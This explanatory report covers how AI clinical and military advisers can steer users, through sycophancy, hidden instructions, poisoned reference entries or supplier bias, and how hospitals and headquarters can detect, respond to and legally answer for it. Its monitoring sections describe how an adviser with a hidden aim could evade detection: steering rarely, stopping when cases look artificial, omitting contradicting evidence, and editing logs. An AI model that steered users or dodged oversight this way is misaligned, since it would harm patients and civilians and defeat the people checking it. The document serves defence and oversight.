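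A clinician who enters an honest mistake isn't steering the adviser, because they have no hidden aim. But someone with a hidden aim can exploit the same tendency of the adviser to go along with what it is told, without hacking anything or planting text in a document. A sales representative can talk a doctor into a diagnosis that needs the company's drug, and the doctor will pass it on to the adviser. An officer who wants a site approved can ask the adviser to confirm that it is a command post. Even the layout of a form may matter. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes tests of how models react when a program highlights one option or makes it the default.

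### How the two effects reinforce each other

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and a doctor is 60% sure which one it is. A colleague who is right 80% of the time, and who hasn't heard the doctor's view, names the same disease. The colleague is four times as likely to agree if the doctor is right as if the doctor is wrong, so the agreement raises the odds from 1.5 to 6, and the doctor can reasonably be 86% sure. But if an AI adviser agrees with whatever the doctor proposes, its agreement is equally likely whether the doctor is right or wrong, and the doctor should still be 60% sure. A doctor who gives the adviser's agreement the same weight as the colleague's will become 86% sure, and 96% sure after asking again and counting the second agreement as new evidence.

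An adviser can steer people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines a model that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. It shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user would probably grow more confident in a wrong hypothesis, because the model leaves out examples that contradict it. In the paper's experiment, people who saw randomly chosen examples encountered cases that didn't fit their hypothesis.

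An attacker can start this process through either the adviser or the doctor. A hidden instruction to the adviser might need to shift the doctor's view only slightly in the first exchange. Once the doctor repeats the idea as their own, the model tends to agree and so reinforces it. An investigator who reads the end of the transcript will find a doctor proposing a diagnosis and an AI supporting it. Alternatively, an outsider can persuade the doctor first, and the adviser's agreement then looks like a second opinion.

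There is good evidence that ordinary flattery doesn't usually escalate like this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or divide it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this convergence, but people still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't talked to it.

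Their explanation is that users learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about an adviser with a hidden aim, because users can't discount a bias they don't know about. The models Lopez and colleagues tested also presented the clinician's ideas as their own analysis, which is harder to discount than praise. Experiments in medicine now support each half of the process, but no trial appears to have studied the whole of it, with doctors swaying a model and its advice then swaying them.

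### Looking for doubt in brain signals

People who follow bad advice may register that something is wrong without acting on it. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this from brain activity during a military-style task. One of the researchers works for Britain's defence science laboratory. Seventeen participants wore a virtual reality headset and a cap of electrodes, and watched the ground from a simulated drone. When an object appeared, a coloured marker showed whether an AI had classed it as a target, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to press a button. The researchers warned participants that the AI made mistakes.

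The researchers then trained software to use the brain activity recorded just after the marker appeared, and combined the participants' answers into simulated teams afterwards. These are the results for teams of eight in poor light:

| How the team decides | AI's cue right | AI's cue wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.0% correct | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Weighting by brain signals alone | about 96% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
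| Brain signals and stated confidence together | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

The 96% is calculated from the other figures, which imply that about 17% of the AI's cues were wrong. When the cue was wrong, a majority vote of eight did slightly worse than a team of two, because the same cue had misled everyone (a common-cause error).

Baker and colleagues emphasise the brain-only method, which beat the majority vote by almost 26 points when the AI's cue was wrong but trailed it by about 3 points when the cue was right. If the cues were wrong less than about one time in ten, the majority vote would do better overall. The combined method looks more useful, since it beat the majority vote whether the cue was right or wrong.

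None of this is ready for use in a headquarters. The paper reports 11.7 million simulated team decisions, but these all recombine the answers of the same 17 people, and no team worked together live. When the cues were wrong, the best individual in each team averaged 82.6%, well above any of the brain-signal methods. An army might gain more by using seeded cases to identify operators who resist bad cues, though it couldn't be sure that the same people would resist next time. The brain-signal methods also seem to depend on the first fraction of a second, when the brain recognises an object. An analyst who spends twenty minutes discussing a building with an AI has no such moment to measure. If the enemy has put a decoy launcher in the picture, the operator's brain will recognise it as a real one, so the signal probably won't reveal the mistake.

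### Monitoring that doesn't depend on suspicion

A hospital can look for steering in several ways while the adviser is in use. Most of these methods have some supporting evidence, but it usually comes from studies of ordinary errors. Nobody seems to have compared how well they detect a steering adviser in a working hospital.

Seeded cases have the most direct support, because Barrit and colleagues' trial was in effect a large set of them. The physicians' reports gave hardly any sign of the steering, but it was obvious when the researchers compared the decisions with answers that experts had agreed on beforehand. In live use, testers can add such cases to the adviser's work under invented names. They have to hold a conversation about each one, since steering may begin only after the first reply. A program could play the doctor, much as GPT-4o played the patients in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence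 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. If the adviser steers at random in one case out of 50, there is a 95% chance that it will steer in at least one of 150 seeded cases. Seeded cases will miss steering that depends on something they lack, such as a particular patient's name. A hidden instruction could also make the adviser stop steering whenever a record looks artificial, so the invented records have to be as untidy as real ones.

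In blind review, specialists read a random sample of real cases and judge the treatment without seeing what the AI recommended. A reviewer who saw the advice first might defer to it too, like the physicians in the research that Columbia DBMI described. Blind review finds harmful decisions whatever caused them, so most of what it finds will be unrelated to steering. On its own, it would have missed Practice Fusion's alert, where each treatment on the menu was defensible for some patient. Reviewers can catch that kind of slant if they also record what they would have prescribed. If they would have chosen an opioid for 30 of 100 patients and the doctors chose one for 50, the difference needs an explanation even if no single prescription was wrong.

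The easiest way to detect an adviser that the user has swayed is to ask it the question again. A program opens a fresh session, gives the model the original record without the doctor's opinion or the earlier conversation, and compares the new answer with the old one. In a military headquarters, the neutral question would be "What is at this site?" Results from Geduk and from Guo and their colleagues suggest that the neutral answer will often be better. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before giving it the clinician's opinion, especially with models that agree easily.

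They also tested two ways of limiting the harm when the doctor has already given an opinion. The first ran the model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of an expert's helpful suggestions. The second added a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure. With three models, this recovered the diagnoses lost to mistaken notes and kept the benefit of good notes, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

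Asking again in a fresh session does not help detect a hidden aim in the model or its instructions, because the fresh session has the same aim. A repeated answer is also not evidence that the answer is correct. MedCity News describes research in which some models gave the same answer 99% to 100% of the time on certain yes-or-no medical tasks but were right only about half the time. Only a changed answer is informative, and to interpret it the hospital first has to measure how often answers change by chance.

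To detect a hidden aim, an organisation can put the same questions to advisers from other suppliers. Conlon and Schwardmann showed that this is practical on a large scale by sending 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and measuring how far each reply favoured the user's view. Hospitals could ask about treatment in the same way and look for one supplier that favours a particular drug. Comparing sites that use the same supplier can reveal local changes, but not a bias that the supplier built in, which would appear everywhere and look normal. If one hospital's adviser recommends a drug twice as often as the others' for similar patients, somebody may have changed its local instructions. As in tests before purchase, models with no hidden aim will often disagree, and some will share blind spots.

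Tracking outcomes is the only method that shows whether patients came to harm, and it can reveal harm that nobody thought to look for. It is slow, and an average can hide the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues compared a sepsis model's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The model's advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. No one had tampered with the model, but an attacker who harmed only complicated patients would produce similar results, so analysts need to break the results down by type of case. The tracking has to be organised, because individual doctors may not learn from what happens to their own patients, as Vinas and colleagues found with the useless drug labels. Tracking outcomes is even harder for an army, which may never find out who was in a building it struck.

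Finally, staff can check the logs for what the adviser left out. Omissions can do harm even without an attacker. In research described in PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, failures to recommend an important test or treatment accounted for 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors. For each kind of case, a specialist lists the options a good answer should mention, and a program counts how often each one appears. Conlon and Schwardmann used a language model to code thousands of conversations in a similar way, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. Every adviser leaves things out, so a single omission means little. It is more suspicious if the adviser mentions the cheaper drug in most answers to neutral test questions but rarely in live conversations. The logs must include the whole conversation and the instructions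 in force at the time, and the hospital should keep its own copy, because a supplier that steers users has a reason to edit the record.

### How many decisions to review

How quickly blind review can work depends on how often the adviser steers. If it steers constantly and 49% of decisions are harmful, the chance that five reviewed decisions include at least one harmful one is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.49)⁵ ≈ 97%

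One harmful decision isn't proof of steering, however. At the 2% rate that Barrit and colleagues found with the well-meaning version, at least one of five decisions would be harmful about 10% of the time. Two is a better threshold for raising the alarm, because constant steering produces two or more harmful decisions in five about 80% of the time, compared with only 0.4% at the 2% rate.

A careful attacker would steer less often. Suppose the adviser steers in one decision out of 50, with the same 49% success, and behaves well in the rest:

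> 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 49% ≈ 2.9%

Telling 2.9% from 2% takes about 1,600 reviewed decisions, if the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the steering. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Share of decisions steered | Overall rate of harmful decisions | Decisions to review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7% | about 100 |
| 1 in 50 | 2.9% | about 1,600 |
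| 1 in 200 | 2.2% | about 23,000 |

If an attacker steers a quarter as often, the hospital has to review roughly fourteen times as many decisions. At 20 a week, 1,600 reviews would take more than a year and a half. If the hospital reviews one decision in ten, it will have made 16,000 decisions by then, and the steering will have added about 150 harmful ones.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if decisions are independent, reviewers never err, and the hospital knows that the honest rate is 2%. Decisions aren't independent when a few doctors make most of them. If reviewers wrongly mark 3% of sound decisions as harmful, the 1,600 grows to about 3,700. If the hospital must estimate the honest rate from another sample of the same kind, such as decisions made before an update, it needs about 3,400 decisions in each sample.

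The hospital can detect steering much more easily if it has some idea where to look. Suppose the steering affects only one group of patients, who account for 4% of decisions, and changes half of the decisions about them. The overall rate of harmful decisions is still 2.9%, but the rate within the group is 25.5%. Reviewing 12 decisions about these patients, and raising the alarm if at least two are harmful, would detect the steering about 85% of the time. The threat model should help reviewers choose which groups to sample, such as patients who could receive an expensive new drug, or sites near the places that a headquarters most wants to protect.

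Checking many groups makes false alarms a problem again. With an honest adviser, the two-in-twelve rule gives a false alarm in about 2.3% of groups, so a hospital that checks 50 groups should expect about one. It can draw a fresh sample of 12 from any group that triggers an alarm. A second false alarm in the same group would be unlikely, while real steering would usually show up again unless the attacker had noticed the first review and stopped.

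## Responding to suspected manipulation and meeting legal duties

When a review finds two harmful decisions among twelve, nobody yet knows whether the cause is an attack, an outdated record or chance. The hospital or headquarters still has to act, because the adviser may be giving more bad advice in the meantime. A plan written beforehand can set out the order:

1. A named person suspends or restricts the adviser.
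2. Staff switch to the fallback, a rehearsed way of making the decision without the AI adviser.
3. Technicians preserve the inputs, the outputs and the version of the model.
4. Investigators find every decision that the adviser may have affected.
5. Doctors or analysts re-examine those patients or targets.
6. The organisation tells everyone who must know.
7. The adviser returns to use once it meets conditions set in advance.

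A doctor who distrusts the AI adviser can ignore it for one patient, but that doesn't protect the next doctor's patients. Every shift therefore needs someone, such as a senior clinician or duty officer, who can suspend it for everybody without asking the supplier or the manager who bought it. A second person should review the suspension within hours, because an enemy might fake signs of tampering to deprive a headquarters of a good adviser.

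### Stopping at once or continuing with extra checks

The choice is easy with the oncologist's language model, since a treatment plan can usually wait a day. It is harder with software that finds strokes on head scans and moves those scans to the front of the queue, because a delay can be fatal.

Suppose that, compared with having no software, an honest version prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 scans and a corrupted one adds 30. The hospital could also keep the software but have a radiologist look briefly at every scan it didn't flag. This slows the urgent cases a little, so the honest version prevents only 3 deaths, but the corrupted one adds only 2. If q is the chance that the software is corrupted, the expected number of lives saved per 1,000 scans is:

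> continuing as normal: 4 × (1 − q) − 30 × q
>
> continuing with checks: 3 × (1 − q) − 2 × q

| Chance of corruption | Continue as normal | Continue with checks | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 20% | −2.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 80% | −23.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the hospital should add the checks once the chance of corruption passes about 3% and stop using the AI once it passes 60%. If no radiologist is free for the checks, it should stop using the AI at about 12%. Staff can only guess at the chance of corruption during an incident, but the checks are the best choice over a range wide enough to allow for a poor guess.

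In the military example, an air-defence crew relies on software to identify approaching aircraft, and the software seems to have mislabelled two. The crew may miss a missile if they stop using it, or shoot down an airliner if they trust it. The commander can keep using its warnings to send people to shelters, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, but forbid the crew to fire unless a separate radar supports the identification. A cruise missile that appears 30 kilometres away at 250 metres a second takes two minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a 30-second check. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second covers the same distance in 20 seconds, which does not. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand whether crews may fire at ballistic missiles based on the software alone. Closing the airspace to civilian flights would make doing so less dangerous.

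An AI adviser that proposes fixed sites for air strikes is more like the oncologist's. The commander can usually suspend it at once, because strikes on buildings can be delayed.

### Why staff need practice without the AI

If the hospital stops using the software, it may not return to the way it worked before, because staff can lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. The calculation above does not account for this.

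The hospital may also have too few people to work without the AI. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the reading workload by 44%, so a clinic that reduced its staff to match would face about 79% more reading if it switched the software off (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79). The gap is far larger for the Army corps in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that once took 2,000. Without Maven, those 20 could handle about one target in a hundred. Realistically, they would have to work from a much shorter list of targets, and the commander needs to know that before planning a campaign around the software.

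Regular shifts without the adviser would show how much work the staff can do and how many errors they make. Some should be unannounced, because an attack would come without warning. It is not known how much practice is enough. Staff working without the adviser also need accurate data. Turning off the language model doesn't protect a patient if the false kidney result is still in the record the doctor reads.

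### What the log must already contain

Investigators have to reconstruct what the model received and what the user saw, and they can't do so from records that nobody kept. A useful log holds:

- the model's complete input, including the operator's instructions and any passages from the reference library
- the model's version and settings, and the result of each signature check
- the full answer and what the screen displayed, including cases in which the software flagged nothing
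- who saw the advice, what they decided and what happened next

To find patients whose tumours a corrupted model failed to flag, a hospital needs log entries for unflagged cases, which are easy to leave out. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides of AI advice as well. Organisations should record acceptances just as carefully.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That is too short to cover a slow attack. A hospital that kept logs for six months and noticed a poisoned detector after nine, which is within the range Abtahi and colleagues estimated, would have no record of the first three months of the attack. Longer storage puts more patient data at risk, so the hospital should restrict access to old logs. It should also send copies to storage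 that nobody can overwrite, in case the intruder can edit the originals.

When an incident begins, technicians should copy all this before they repair or update anything. If the hospital rents the model, it should ask the supplier to freeze the current version, because that version might otherwise be gone the next day.

### Finding and re-examining the decisions

Suppose an editor discovers on June 10 that a false entry about a blood thinner has been in the reference library since March 3. According to the log, the adviser used it in 1,400 answers, 380 of them about particular patients. Ninety of those patients received the treatment that the entry recommended, and 25 are still taking it. A doctor should phone those 25 the same day. The other 65 need a review, and the remaining 290 eventually need one too, because bad advice can affect a dose even when the doctor doesn't follow it fully.

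It is often unclear when the fault began, so the search has to go back to the last time the adviser passed a test that could have revealed it. Reviewers should work from the original data, without the suspect adviser's answers, and trace any copies of those answers in later notes or in letters to other hospitals. At Minab, a correct note in an unconnected system never reached the planners.

A headquarters should put targets still awaiting a strike on hold until analysts confirm them with independent evidence. It has to investigate who was present at strikes already carried out. Analysts also have to look for real threats that the AI adviser left off the list.

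### Telling others and returning to use

Staff on every shift need to know first, because they may still be acting on the old advice. Patients whose treatment may have changed need to know too, and so do other users of the same model.

Under the AI Act's future rules, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This makes sense for ordinary faults, which the supplier is best placed to fix. But if the supplier is steering doctors, as Practice Fusion did, this notification alerts the company responsible. A hospital that automatically copies its logs to separate storage can notify the supplier without risking the evidence.

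In the United States, hospitals must report to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), within ten working days, any death that a medical device may have caused. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has opened its network to reports of AI-related risks from health care providers. Pooled reports can reveal a corrupted model that causes one bad decision a month at each of a thousand hospitals, when each hospital alone would see what looks like an isolated mistake. Armies seem to have no comparable public scheme, and they have reason to keep an enemy from learning that its attack worked.

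Investigators should find the cause, or close every plausible route of attack, before the hospital puts the adviser back into use. The team should then repeat the attack that succeeded, as many times as the original test's pass mark requires. After that, the adviser can run in the background for a period, as a new version would. At least two people should approve its return, none of whom was involved in buying it. If nobody finds the cause, reinstalling the same software does little to show that the adviser is safe, and the hospital may have to restrict it permanently or replace it.

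### Legal duties in medicine

American law treats software that analyses scans as a medical device. But since 2016 it has exempted software that gives doctors recommendations without analysing images or signals, if doctors can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The FDA explains where it draws this line in its guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026. The lung detection software is therefore a device, while the oncologist's language model may be exempt. The exemption depends on whether doctors can check the reasoning, and the experiments described earlier give little assurance that they actually do so.

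Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security rules for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, a manufacturer applying to sell one has had to:

- plan how it will find and fix security flaws after sale
- show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security
- provide updates
- list the device's software components

These rules don't help with exempt software, or with most scanners that hospitals already owned. The component list also wouldn't reveal a poisoned training set.

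The AI Act is more specific about AI, but its main rules for medical systems don't apply yet. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the dates after the July 2026 amendment. The rules for high-risk systems will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, and to emergency patient triage systems that fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from December 2, 2027.

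| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Supplier | Let users understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely, and help them stay aware of automation bias |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Supplier | State how accurate the system is, and protect it against errors, intruders, poisoned data and altered inputs |
| 26, use | Hospital | Assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend it and report if it may be dangerous |

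Lawmakers postponed these rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, European bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that device makers had wanted the AI requirements applied through existing medical device law. They lost that argument, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already protects patients equally well and the AI Act's duties can be reduced, so the details for hospitals may still change.

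The duty about automation bias is probably the weakest of these. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility between suppliers and users. The supplier has to make awareness of the bias possible, but awareness doesn't reliably protect anyone, as the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. The 2026 amendment (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) also relaxed a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding.

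### Legal duties in war

None of this applies to a military headquarters, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that the Act's drafters considered public international law the more appropriate framework. The exemption depends on the use, so the same language model can be regulated in a hospital and exempt in an army. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a system that soldiers share with police, and Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security.

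The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. The United States hasn't ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. A credible warning that the AI adviser has been compromised should therefore lead commanders to recheck the targets it proposed.

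What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, and commanders under fire can do less than planners who have a week. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't use time pressure as an excuse if its own choice of a fast AI system created the pressure. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and the group also wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting. The argument seems strong for fixed sites, which an army can usually strike later, and weaker for an incoming missile, where the enemy's attack limits the time to respond.

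The current version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2023 and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which may find and rank targets for an operator to choose from. Because it is a policy on weapon systems, it doesn't clearly cover separate software such as Maven, which prepares target lists but doesn't fire anything.

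Legal scholars have criticised this focus on weapons. Drawing on reports about Israel's systems, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI advisers increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from legally important decisions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that if an officer passively approves whatever the adviser recommends, the adviser becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. They see a case for adding advisers to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, for starting separate talks, or for making no special rules, and leave the choice to governments.

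### Who is responsible for the harm

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no single soldier is to blame. Convicting a commander is much harder. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who honestly relied on a corrupted AI adviser might therefore have committed no crime, but one who ignored a warning about it would have a weaker defence. Blanchard and Bruun add that investigators may struggle to trace how an AI adviser reached its output, especially when it influenced several early stages of targeting.

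In medicine, a supplier may be liable for a defective product. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't escape liability for a defect just because a hacker exploited it. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for instance if it kept using an AI adviser after repeated alarms.

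Courts usually judge a doctor by whether a reasonably careful colleague could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people apply this standard. They surveyed laypeople in the United States, where juries decide such cases, and laypeople and physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

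| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip.)

All three groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice. Those doctors had also given a nonstandard dose, so the dose itself may explain some of the low rating. Comparing the second and third rows separates the two effects, because the patient received a nonstandard dose in both. US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose, and German physicians 0.76 points higher. German adults' ratings did not differ significantly. When the AI recommended a nonstandard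 dose, every group gave statistically equivalent ratings to doctors who followed the advice and doctors who rejected it.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily stand in the way of medical AI, whereas earlier legal scholarship had suggested it would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice. But a legal advantage for following AI advice may discourage doctors from rejecting it when doing so would stop an attack. If an intruder changes a kidney result from 32 to 92, the AI will recommend the standard dose. A doctor who distrusts the number and gives less is then in the lowest-rated position if the patient does badly.

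The size of that deterrent is uncertain. Even the lowest averages were above the middle of the scale, and participants rated one written case instead of hearing a trial. Under rules set in advance, the researchers also excluded nearly half of the original US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. Nothing in the case suggested that the AI was faulty, and a jury that knew about a tampering alarm might well side with the doctor who refused.

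A hospital can make that defence easier by stating in its policy that doctors may set advice aside while they verify it, and by logging every alarm alongside the decisions made that day. The policy wouldn't bind a court, but the doctor would have evidence of why refusing the advice was reasonable at the time.
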